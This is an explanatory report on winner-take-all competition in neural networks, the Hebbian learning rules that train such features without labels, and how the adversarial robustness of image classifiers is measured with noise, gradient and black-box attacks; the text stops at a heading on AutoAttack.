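# Winner-take-all mechanisms and the robustness of unsupervised image features

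## What is a winner-take-all layer, and what is claimed for its features?

A winner-take-all (WTA) layer is a layer of an artificial neural network in which the units that respond most strongly to an input suppress the rest. The idea comes from models of the visual cortex. Since the 1970s, researchers have used it to train networks to find recurring patterns in unlabelled images. Some more recent papers claim that patterns learned this way are also robust, meaning that they keep working on noisy, partly covered or deliberately altered images that an ordinarily trained network gets wrong.

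### Units, features and readouts

A unit receives a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. For unit $j$, with inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, the sum is

$$u_j = \sum_i w_{ij} x_i$$

A unit's weights form its weight vector. Much of the research on this topic uses MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. A unit connected to every pixel therefore has 784 weights, which can be displayed as a 28 × 28 picture. If the input and the weight vector both have length 1, $u_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the input shows the same pattern as the weights. This is why the weight vector of a competing unit is called a prototype.

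An activation function then converts the sums into outputs, called activations. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is applied to each unit separately, whereas in a WTA layer a unit's output also depends on how strongly the other units respond.

A feature is the pattern that a unit detects, such as a pen stroke, and the unit's activation measures how strongly the image matches it. A classifier called the readout then identifies which digit the image shows. It is trained with labels on top of the features, which no longer change.

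Supervised learning finds the weights using images with correct labels attached, while unsupervised learning uses only the images. Backpropagation, the standard supervised method, compares the network's output with the correct label, works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight affected the error, and adjusts every weight to reduce that error. Most of the networks called "unsupervised" in this literature still use labels to train the readout, which is the final layer. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, used mutually inhibiting units to learn the lower layer from unlabelled data, then trained the upper layer on labels in the usual way. They reported performance comparable to that of standard networks trained end to end with backpropagation.

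### Four kinds of competition

Take a layer of four units whose sums are (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1). ReLU would pass on all four unchanged, since all are positive.

Hard WTA keeps one unit active and sets the others to zero. Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, defines it so that the output only marks the winner:

$$y_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_j > u_l \text{ for all } l \neq j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

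The example becomes (1, 0, 0, 0). Other researchers let the winner keep its value, which gives (0.9, 0, 0, 0). *A learning framework for winner-take-all networks with stochastic synapses* (2017) calls these the argmax and max forms, and points out that standard backpropagation can train the max form directly. If a small disturbance leaves the same unit winning, the argmax output doesn't change, while the max output changes with the winner's sum.

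Soft WTA gives every unit a share of the activity, usually through the softmax function:

$$y_j = \frac{b^{u_j}}{\sum_l b^{u_l}}$$

With the base $b = e \approx 2.718$, the four units get about (0.35, 0.26, 0.23, 0.16), which is a fairly feeble sort of victory. A larger base sharpens the contest: with $b = e^{10}$ the shares are roughly (0.936, 0.047, 0.017, 0.0003). Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, a study of unsupervised soft WTA networks, therefore treat hard WTA as the special case of an infinite base. (Their version also adds a learned bias to each exponent.)

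In k-WTA, the $k$ largest activations pass unchanged and the rest become zero. The formula in Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, is

$$y_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest sums} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$ the output is (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0). Layers differ in width, so Xiao and colleagues fix a fraction $\gamma$ instead of $k$, and a layer of $N$ units keeps $\lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$ of them.

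Local WTA (LWTA) divides the layer into small blocks and holds a separate contest in each. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, in *Compete to Compute*, use

$$y_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j \geq u_l \text{ for every unit } l \text{ in the same block} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With blocks of two, the example splits into (0.9, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.1), and the output is (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0). The unit at 0.5 keeps its value while the stronger unit at 0.6 is set to zero, because the stronger unit shares a block with the one at 0.9. Max-pooling, a common operation in image networks, would select the same two values but output only (0.9, 0.5). LWTA keeps all four positions, so the next layer also receives information about which unit won in each block.

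Softmax changes smoothly with its input, whereas k-WTA and LWTA can jump. Suppose a slight change to the image raises the third sum from 0.5 to 0.61. The k-WTA output switches from (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0, 0.61, 0), so the second unit turns off and the third turns on. The third unit's softmax share (with base $e$) rises only from 0.23 to 0.25.

### From the cortex to image classifiers

In many parts of the brain, neurons excite their close neighbours and inhibit others over a wider area, an arrangement known as lateral inhibition. Maass describes two ways such a circuit could pick a winner. If neurons signal by firing rate, the one that fires most often inhibits its competitors most strongly and eventually silences them. If they signal by timing, the earliest to fire can inhibit the others before they fire.

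*Self-organization of orientation sensitive cells in the striate cortex* (von der Malsburg, 1973) described an early model that combined this wiring with learning. The model had 338 cells, half excitatory and half inhibitory, connected at random to a "retina" of 19 cells. The stimuli were nine light bars at different orientations. Whenever an input fibre and an excitatory cell were active together, the model strengthened the connection between them, then rescaled all of that cell's input connections to keep their sum constant, so some connections could grow only if others shrank. Von der Malsburg added the rescaling because connections that only grew would eventually make the circuit unstable. After twenty presentations of all the bars, individual cells responded to a single orientation, and cells with similar preferences tended to cluster, much as they do in the cortex of cats and monkeys.

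This first model already showed a kind of robustness, since background noise in the input during learning did not disrupt it. The modern claim concerns robustness to noise that appears after training.

During the 1970s and 1980s Stephen Grossberg, Teuvo Kohonen and others developed related schemes, and the family became known as competitive learning. The units start with different random weights, their total strength is limited, and they compete to respond to each input. In the simplest version, the winner then shifts its weights slightly towards that input, so different units end up specialising in different groups of patterns.

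Later work also used winner-take-all competition in supervised learning, so readers can't tell from the term "winner-take-all" in a paper's title whether the network learned from labels. Srivastava and colleagues trained their LWTA networks with labels and backpropagation, passing the error signal only through the winning units. They wanted to remedy catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old task while learning a new one. After learning the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, their network misclassified 6.12% of the first group, compared with 16.63% for a ReLU network.

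### The robustness claim

A perturbation is a change to a test image that is meant to keep its correct label the same, such as random noise, a covered patch, or an adversarial change calculated to make the network fail. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attack may make, usually measured per pixel in this report, so ε = 16/255 lets each pixel change by at most 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a stated perturbation or attack.

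The claim is that image classifiers lose less accuracy under perturbation when their features are learned by unsupervised competition rather than by backpropagation. Patel and Kozma (2020) present this link as causal in their title, *Unsupervised Features Extracted using Winner-Take-All Mechanism Lead to Robust Image Classification*.

A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a competitive network is more robust, because these networks often start lower and so have less accuracy to lose. On MNIST, Moraitis and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 97.80% for their soft WTA network with a readout and 98.65% for a backpropagated network with the same number of hidden units. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, the figures were 87.46% and 90.55%. Comparing robust accuracy at matching values of ε is more informative, because it shows whether the competitive network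 overtakes the other one and at what strength of perturbation.

### Learned weights or competitive activation?

There are two different claims about the robustness of winner-take-all features. The first is that the learned weights are robust because competition leads the units to better prototypes. The second is that the competitive activation function is robust, regardless of the weights.

*Activation Learning by Local Competitions* (2022) attributes robustness to the learned weights. It compares the features that a two-layer network learned from MNIST under a local competitive rule with those the same network learned by backpropagation. The competitive features are close to zero at the edges of the image, where the pixels rarely carry information. The backpropagated features look more random and spread over the whole image, and the paper argues that this makes the network more susceptible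 to attack.

Simple arithmetic supports the reasoning. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε can shift a unit's sum by as much as

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_{ij}|$$

by moving each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign. For 784 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 16/255, that comes to about 0.49, enough to lift the second unit in the earlier example from 0.6 past the winner at 0.9. Weights on uninformative pixels add to this total and contribute little to recognition. Still, the look of a feature is indirect evidence, and only an attack on the trained network can show how much the tidier weights are worth.

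*Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Method using Hierarchical Competitive Learning* (2020) argues that backpropagation keeps only the features that the task requires, whereas competitive learning covers everything in the input. Having more features to draw on "is expected to increase the resistance to adversarial attacks", though it requires a larger network. This claim is an expectation from the discussion section, not a measurement, and it is in tension with the argument that competitive features are good because they ignore part of the image.

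Xiao and colleagues make the clearest case for the activation function. They replaced ReLU with k-WTA in otherwise standard networks and trained them with labels and backpropagation. They argue that the jumps described above deprive an attacker of a usable gradient, the quantity that indicates how to change each pixel for the greatest effect. This argument does not require better prototypes. Alexos, Panousis and Chatzis (2020) make a related claim for LWTA, but they combine it with posterior sampling, which draws randomly from a probability distribution fitted during training. Any gain could therefore come from the competition, the randomness or the combination of the two.

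The two claims predict different things. If the weights protect, a network should stay robust when someone trains it by competition and then swaps in an ordinary activation function. If the activation protects, putting k-WTA into a backpropagated network should be enough. The most common experiment, an unsupervised WTA network against a supervised backpropagation network, can't tell these apart, because it changes the labels, the learning rule and the activation function all at once. The first two rows of the table show the problem. ("Hebbian" describes a weight update that uses only the activity of the two units a connection joins, and the weight itself.)

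| Network | Do labels shape the features? | Learning rule for the features | Hidden activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moraitis and colleagues, soft WTA network | No | Hebbian | Softmax |
| Moraitis and colleagues, main baseline | Yes | Backpropagation | ReLU |
| Moraitis and colleagues, softmax control | Yes | Backpropagation | Softmax |
| Moraitis and colleagues, clustering control | No | K-means | ReLU |
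| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Backpropagation | k-WTA |

Moraitis and colleagues recognised this difficulty and ran the two controls in the table, along with another based on principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data. They concluded that the robustness came from the learned representations rather than the activation function. The softmax control holds the activation fixed, so it is good evidence against the idea that softmax alone explains the robustness, but it changes both the labels and the learning rule. K-means, which sorts images into clusters and uses the cluster averages as prototypes, removes the difference in labels. With softmax, however, it reached a clean accuracy of only 53.64% on MNIST, against 91.06% for the Hebbian network of the same size. They therefore used K-means with a ReLU instead, so that comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the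 activation function.

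## How does competition learn features without labels?

Competition decides which units learn from an image, and a learning rule determines how their weights change. In most of these networks, the rule is based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 idea that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. A literal formula for this idea fails because the weights never stop growing. Later rules keep Hebb's idea but limit the weights and add a way to make different units learn different patterns.

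### From Hebb to Oja

For a unit with the weighted sum $u = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the plain Hebbian rule is

$$\Delta w_i = \eta \, u \, x_i$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of each step.

For a two-pixel image x = (0.8, 0.6), a unit with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 0.8. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights change by (0.064, 0.048), which raises the sum to 0.88. Each further showing of the image multiplies the sum by 1.1, so after a hundred showings it is about 11,000.

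Showing different images doesn't help. MIT's *PCA by neurons*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general argument. If the weights change continuously, their squared length changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\|w\|^2}{dt} = 2\eta u^2$$

which is never negative. A negative response is no escape either, since the rule then moves the weights away from the image and makes the response more negative still.

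Von der Malsburg dealt with this by rescaling the weights after every step. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, built the rescaling into the rule itself. Start by dividing the weights by their new length after each Hebbian step:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i + \eta u x_i}{\|w + \eta u x\|}$$

If the weight vector had length 1 before the step, the denominator is about $1 + \eta u^2$. For small $\eta$, dividing by that is nearly the same as multiplying by $1 - \eta u^2$. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in $\eta^2$ leaves Oja's rule:

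$$\Delta w_i = \eta \, u \, (x_i - u w_i)$$

The first term is Hebb's, and the second is a decay that grows with the unit's response. The squared length of the weight vector now changes at the rate $2\eta u^2 (1 - \|w\|^2)$, which is positive below length 1 and negative above it, so the length settles at 1. The rule is also more local than the division it replaces, because updating a connection requires only its own weight, its input and the unit's response, whereas the division requires all of the unit's weights.

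Oja also showed that if a single direction gives the largest mean squared response over the data, the weights of such a unit converge to that direction or its exact opposite. For data centred on zero, this direction is the first principal component. If every input is the same pattern plus symmetric random noise, the direction is the pattern itself, so the unit recovers the clean pattern from noisy examples.

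Oja's analysis covers one unit without lateral connections. A hundred such units given the same input would all learn the same pattern. Because pixel values are never negative, that pattern is usually close to the average of all the images, which is a blur. Sanger's rule prevents this duplication by subtracting from each unit's input whatever the earlier units already account for, so the units learn successive principal components. Competition also prevents the duplication, but it produces quite different features.

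### Pull the winner in, push a runner-up away

In the full version of Krotov and Hopfield's model, every hidden unit inhibits the others until the activities settle and only a few units remain active. Units with activity above a threshold then move their weights towards the image, which is Hebbian learning. Active units below the threshold move their weights away from it, which is anti-Hebbian learning. Silent units don't change. This is slow because the activities have to settle separately for every training image.

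Their experiments use a shortcut, which ranks the units by their weighted sums and skips the simulation. With the weights normalised to unit size, the update for unit $j$ is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, g_j \left( x_i - \langle w_j, x \rangle \, w_{ij} \right), \qquad g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for the top-ranked unit} \\ -\delta & \text{for one lower-ranked unit} \\ 0 & \text{for all others} \end{cases}$$

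In the simplest case, the lower-ranked unit is the runner-up. The value of $\delta$ was 0.4 on MNIST. The product in the bracket is a generalised weighted sum, $\langle w_j, x \rangle = \sum_i |w_{ij}|^{p-2} w_{ij} x_i$, which equals the ordinary weighted sum $u_j$ when $p = 2$. If $g_j$ is also set to $u_j$, the formula reduces to Oja's rule.

The exponent $p$ determines which kind of length the rule holds fixed. The weights of each unit converge to

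$$\sum_i |w_{ij}|^p = 1$$

so $p = 2$ gives ordinary length, and a higher $p$ makes large weights count for more in the total. Krotov and Hopfield used $p = 4$. Strictly, their proof of convergence covers only Hebbian updates, since a negative $g_j$ pushes the length away from 1 instead of towards it. They report that the weights converge anyway as long as $\delta$ is small.

The anti-Hebbian step stops two units from settling on the same pattern. It also creates negative weights, even though pixel values are never negative. In twenty MNIST features that Krotov and Hopfield display, the weights range from −0.48 to 0.585, so the features encode both where ink is present and where it is absent. Some features resemble whole digits, others resemble a slanted line or a corner, and one counts as evidence for a 7 and against a 0.

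The clean-accuracy test used 2,000 hidden units trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images, with an added readout. The network reached 98.48% on the test images, compared with about 98.5% for a network of the same size trained end to end with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, it reached 50.75%, compared with 55.26% for backpropagation. Neither network's design encoded which pixels are neighbours, which is a severe handicap on photographs.

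The draw on MNIST is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that the activation function was tuned. When they classified images, Krotov and Hopfield dropped the competition and passed each unit's sum through a ReLU raised to a power. Errors on MNIST were lowest at a power of about 4.5. At that power, a sum 1.5 times as large as another produces an activation about 6 times as large, so strongly responding units dominate the readout even though no unit suppresses any other. On CIFAR-10, the competitive network used a power of 10 and the baseline used an ordinary ReLU.

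The second is that MNIST is easy enough for untrained features to do well on it. Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019), in *Biologically plausible deep learning*, compared hidden weights learned by several unsupervised methods with weights fixed at random values, and then trained only the readout. With large hidden layers, the unsupervised features did no better than the random ones. When each hidden unit was connected to only a small patch of the image, random edge detectors reached 98.9%, and backpropagation with the same patch-wise connections reached 98.8%. Illing and colleagues tested principal components, independent components and sparse coding, not the Krotov-Hopfield rule, so its features may still be better than random ones, but high clean accuracy on MNIST can't show that.

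Krotov and Hopfield noticed that their features ignore the blank edges of the images, whereas an attacker could use those edges to exploit features learned by backpropagation. Accuracy on clean images does not show this difference, which *Activation Learning by Local Competitions* later noted as well.

### SoftHebb: each unit learns in proportion to its share

Krotov and Hopfield's analysis fixes the length of each weight vector but gives no formula for the pattern a unit will learn. Moraitis and colleagues set out to supply one for soft WTA. Their SoftHebb rule is

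$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, y_j \, (x_i - u_j w_{ij})$$

This is Oja's rule, except that the factor in front of the bracket is $y_j$, the unit's softmax share of the layer's activity, instead of its own sum $u_j$. A unit that responds weakly compared with the others therefore hardly learns from the image, even if its sum is large.

Return to the image (0.8, 0.6) and give the layer two units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and equal biases. Their sums are 0.8 and 0.6. Moraitis and colleagues used a softmax base of 1000 in their main MNIST experiment, which gives

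$$y_1 = \frac{1000^{0.8}}{1000^{0.8} + 1000^{0.6}} \approx 0.80, \qquad y_2 \approx 0.20$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight changes are

$$\Delta w_1 \approx 0.1 \times 0.80 \times \big[(0.8,\ 0.6) - 0.8\,(1,\ 0)\big] = (0,\ 0.048)$$

$$\Delta w_2 \approx 0.1 \times 0.20 \times \big[(0.8,\ 0.6) - 0.6\,(0,\ 1)\big] = (0.016,\ 0)$$

Both units' weights turn towards the image, the first unit's about three times as far. If the same image were presented again, the first unit's share would be 0.82. The table shows the results of the other rules for the same image and starting weights.

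| Rule | Change to the first unit, from (1, 0) | Change to the second unit, from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Hebbian | (0.064, 0.048) | (0.048, 0.036) |
| Oja | (0, 0.048) | (0.048, 0) |
| Krotov and Hopfield, $\delta = 0.4$ | (0, 0.060) | (−0.032, 0) |
| Moraitis and colleagues, base 1000 | (0, 0.048) | (0.016, 0) |

Oja's rule turns the two units towards the image by the same amount, so a layer without competition ends up with copies of a single feature. The Krotov-Hopfield rule moves the two units apart. SoftHebb has no repulsion, so it relies on the winner's larger share to keep the units distinct. This makes the softmax base important, because with base $e$ the shares would be 0.55 and 0.45, and nearly every image would pull both units towards it.

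*Context association in pyramidal neurons through local synaptic plasticity in apical dendrites* found this kind of duplication when using a k-WTA variant of the Krotov-Hopfield rule, with several units tuned to the same feature. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because the rule moves all the active units towards the whole input, including any part that another unit already represents.

### Why the weights settle on an average

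Learning comes to rest when the updates cancel out over the whole dataset. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all images, the expected SoftHebb update for unit $j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_j] = \eta \left( \mathbb{E}[y_j x] - \mathbb{E}[y_j u_j] \, w_j \right)$$

Setting this to zero gives

$$w_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y_j x]}{\mathbb{E}[y_j u_j]}$$

The numerator is an average of the images, each weighted by the unit's share of the response. The denominator is a single number, so it affects the length of the weight vector but not its direction. If the denominator is not zero, taking the dot product of both sides with $w_j$ and using $u_j = w_j \cdot x$ gives $\|w_j\|^2 = 1$. The weight vector is therefore the unit's response-weighted average image, scaled to length 1.

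Suppose now that a unit responds to the images of one group and to hardly anything else. Its weights settle at

$$w_j = \frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of that group. For example, let the group contain just two images, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the unit have a share of 1 for each. Their mean is (0.8, 0.4), which scales to about (0.894, 0.447). At those weights the first image produces an update of $\eta\,(0.2, -0.4)$ and the second an update of $\eta\,(-0.2, 0.4)$. The two cancel exactly.

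Moraitis and colleagues reach the same result from a probabilistic model. They assume that a hidden cause generates each image, such as a particular digit in a particular handwriting style, and that the layer has one unit for each cause. The softmax output $y_j$ is then the network's estimate of the probability that cause $j$ produced the image. They prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is smallest when the model's weights are the normalised means of the causes. The SoftHebb updates cancel at these same weights. A companion rule adjusts each unit's bias until it equals the logarithm of how often the unit's cause occurs.

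The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The number of causes is known, and each image has exactly one. Someone must choose the number of units in advance, and Moraitis and colleagues concede that this may count as a form of human supervision.
- Within a cause, the pixels vary independently of one another.
- The causes overlap little, so that a unit's share is negligible for images from other causes.
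- The images of each cause lie symmetrically around their mean, so that weighting them by the unit's share doesn't shift the average.

Real digits satisfy these assumptions only roughly, since neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke don't vary independently. Moraitis and colleagues consider the assumptions "quite valid" for MNIST because its classes form fairly clear clusters in pixel space. They expect diminishing returns on more complex images and propose multilayer networks for those. They used 2,000 units for MNIST's ten digits, which leaves room for many styles of each digit.

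The theorem shows that the expected weight update is zero at the ideal weights, but it doesn't show that a network with random initial weights will reach them. The expected update can also be zero at weights that give useless features. If all the units had identical weights and biases, for example, each would take an equal share of every image, and they would all settle on the average of the dataset. Random initial weights and a large softmax base make this collapse less likely, but the evidence that SoftHebb finds good prototypes is empirical.

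The evidence that competition can learn useful features without labels is fairly good on MNIST. Moraitis and colleagues labelled each unit in a soft winner-take-all (WTA) network with the digit that most often made it win, then classified each test image by its winning unit. This reached 96.31% accuracy without a trained readout. A hard WTA network using the same weight rule did slightly worse on MNIST. Hard WTA was only 0.03 percentage points ahead on Fashion-MNIST, and soft WTA led by only 50.27% to 49.78% on CIFAR-10 in preliminary tests. Softness improved learning speed more than accuracy, since the soft network's weights converged in fewer training examples.

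In hard winner-take-all, each unit converges to the normalised mean of the images it wins. The method is therefore closely related to K-means, which Moraitis and colleagues used as a control in their robustness tests. If SoftHebb's features withstand attacks better than those of K-means, averaging alone can't explain the difference.

### Learning from the timing of spikes

A related family of rules uses the timing of spikes, the brief pulses that biological neurons send. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a connection typically grows stronger when an input spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker when it arrives just after. Lecture slides from MIT therefore class STDP as temporally asymmetric, unlike the Hebbian and Oja rules. The competition comes from lateral inhibition. In *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, for example,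 active excitatory neurons excite a pool of inhibitory neurons, which suppress nearby excitatory neurons. Nessler and colleagues, whose work SoftHebb builds on, used a rule that changes a neuron's weights only when that neuron fires. With binary inputs, their update is $\eta(e^{-w} - 1)$ if the input was active and $-\eta$ if it was not. These updates cancel on average when $w = \ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the input is active when the neuron fires, so the weights again describe a typical input. *Learning Probabilistic Inference through Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity* proves a similar result for larger networks, though it guarantees convergence only to a local minimum. Illing and colleagues list MNIST accuracies of 95% for a purely unsupervised spiking network by Diehl and Cook, and 98.4% for one with three convolutional layers and a separate supervised classifier.

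### Winner-take-all autoencoders

A network can also learn without labels through backpropagation. In an autoencoder, an encoder turns an image into a set of activations, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from them. The error is the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the image takes the place of the label. Without restrictions, such a network may simply copy its input. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) found that convolutional autoencoders did this even when random noise or the removal of half the hidden units made copying harder, so they used competition to prevent it.

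The first method, lifetime sparsity, limits how often each unit may be active. The network keeps only the largest few per cent of each unit's activations across a batch of training images and sets the rest to zero. With 100 images and a limit of 5%, each unit stays active for the five images that activate it most strongly. The decoder reconstructs every image from the remaining activations, and backpropagation sends the error only through those.

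In hard WTA, units compete to respond to each image, and a unit that never wins never learns. Under lifetime sparsity, images compete for each unit instead. Every unit wins for at least one image in every batch, which avoids the common problem of units going permanently unused. However, lifetime sparsity doesn't fix how many units respond to a given image.

The share of activations kept during training controls what the units learn. When Makhzani and Frey kept a large share, the features were tiny local marks. A smaller share gave longer pen strokes, which were more useful for classification. When the share was too small, the features became so global that they no longer split a digit into parts.

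The second method, spatial sparsity, applies to convolutional networks. Each small filter in such a network slides across the image and records its response at every position in a grid called a feature map. The network keeps the single largest response in each map and sets the rest to zero, so a layer with 128 filters must rebuild the image from 128 activations, one per filter. Makhzani and Frey then combined the two methods. In a batch of 100 images, each filter has 100 spatial winners, and lifetime sparsity keeps only the strongest few per cent.

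A linear readout classified the resulting features. On MNIST, a single fully connected layer of 2,000 units reached 98.80%, slightly above both Krotov and Hopfield's network and SoftHebb at the same width, and two stacked convolutional layers reached 99.52%. The advantage of learning without labels was clearest when labels were scarce. With only 300 labelled digits, the stacked network reached 96.53%, compared with 92.82% for a supervised convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, three stacked layers reached 80.1%, far above the single-layer Hebbian networks at about 50% but below a supervised network at 88.3%. The stacked network differs from the Hebbian networks in convolution, depth and preprocessing, so these figures don't show that backpropagation found better features than a Hebbian rule would have.

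Makhzani and Frey switched the sparsity off after training and computed the final features with ordinary ReLUs, because this classified better. Krotov and Hopfield's network also classifies without competition, whereas SoftHebb keeps its softmax. Any robustness in the first two models would have to come from the weights that competition helped to form, since they don't use the competitive activation at test time.

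## How is robustness tested, and when can a test mislead?

Robustness tests differ mainly in how the change to the image is chosen. Noise is random, whereas an attack searches for the change that does the most damage, so a network can withstand heavy noise and still fail completely under attack. An attack may fail because the network is robust or because the attack was weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

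### Random noise and missing pixels

The mildest test adds random noise to every pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why this does so little harm: the noise is as likely to raise a unit's sum as to lower it, so most of its effects cancel out. In the earlier example of a unit with 784 weights of size 0.01, an attacker with ε = 16/255 could shift the sum by 0.49. If each pixel moves by the same amount but up or down at random, the typical shift is

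$$\varepsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_{ij}^2} \approx 0.018$$

which is 28 times smaller.

Training on noise gives little protection against an attack either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a supervised MNIST network with ε = 0.25, and it misclassified 89.4% of the images. Networks trained with random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. A network trained on attacked images misclassified only 17.9%.

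Random tests also miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Noise is still worth testing because real images contain it. Carlini and colleagues suggest raising its strength in steps.

Erasing sets randomly chosen pixels to zero, while covering replaces a whole patch. Both change only some pixels, but can change each by up to the full brightness range, so researchers usually describe them by the share of pixels affected instead of by ε. The effect also depends on the replacement value. Erasing pixel $i$ removes $w_{ij} x_i$ from a unit's sum, so it has no effect if the pixel is already black, as most MNIST pixels are. A white patch of the same size is a different test because it turns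 black pixels white.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

A classifier's loss rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. An attack changes an image's pixels to raise the loss, which training lowered by changing the weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L(x, y)$ shows how quickly the loss for image $x$ with label $y$ rises as each pixel gets brighter. Networks that learned by a Hebbian rule can be attacked this way too, because the attacker differentiates the finished network and doesn't need to know how it learned.

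Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained convolutional network on MNIST from 99.2% to 6.4%. People can often still read the digits after such a large change because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

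FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, which may point the wrong way after a large step. Carlini and colleagues advise against using it alone, noting that its inventors never meant it as a strong test.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient at each one:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
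3. Move each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$, the step size, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from black to white.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of iterations is complete.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

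where $\Pi$, the projection, is the correction in step 4. Suppose a pixel has the original value 0.50, with ε = 0.1 and $\alpha$ = 0.025. If it starts at 0.59 and the gradient is positive, it moves to 0.615, and the projection brings it back to 0.60. If the gradient then turns negative, the pixel moves down to 0.575. FGSM can't change course like this.

The step size and the number of iterations have to suit each other. Mądry and colleagues used a step size of $\alpha$ = 0.01 with ε = 0.3 on MNIST. A mid-grey pixel that starts at the bottom of its permitted range would need 60 steps to reach the top. Larger steps cross the range in fewer iterations but may overshoot the most damaging point. Restarts repeat the whole attack from new random points, and the image counts as misclassified if any attempt succeeds.

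The table shows how much these settings matter. Mądry and colleagues made one MNIST network robust by adversarial training, which means training on images altered by PGD, and then attacked it at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

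The network is the same in every row, but its error rate under the strongest attack is more than twice that under FGSM. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations to check that the attack doesn't improve. They say attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though they cite a case elsewhere that needed a million.

### Attacks that don't need the gradient

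FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, because the attacker needs the network's weights. Black-box attacks, which don't need the weights, are usually weaker but can succeed where a network's gradient is useless.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it, and tries the resulting images on the target. This often works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, but its success depends heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Seven-step PGD on the network itself cut this to 50.0%. Images made by attacking an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, while images made by attacking an ordinarily trained version reduced it only to 86.0%, 1.3 points below its clean accuracy.

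In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. This is a particular problem when testing WTA networks, because a WTA network that correctly classifies adversarial images made with a network trained by backpropagation may simply have different weaknesses. A closer substitute would keep the WTA network's weights and replace only its activation function. The attacker can also label the training images with the target network's predictions and train the substitute on those, as Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) describe in *Beware the Black-Box*.

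Query-based attacks send altered images to the target and use its answers. Score-based attacks use the probability it gives each class. One method adds and subtracts random noise $\delta_i$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and estimates the gradient from the differences in loss:

$$\nabla_x L(x, y) \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[L(x + \delta_i, y) - L(x - \delta_i, y)\big] \, \delta_i$$

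Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, for example, moves along the border between two classes to find a misclassified image closer to the original. These attacks are slow, and Carlini and colleagues say that more than 100,000 queries is not unusual.

### AutoAttack

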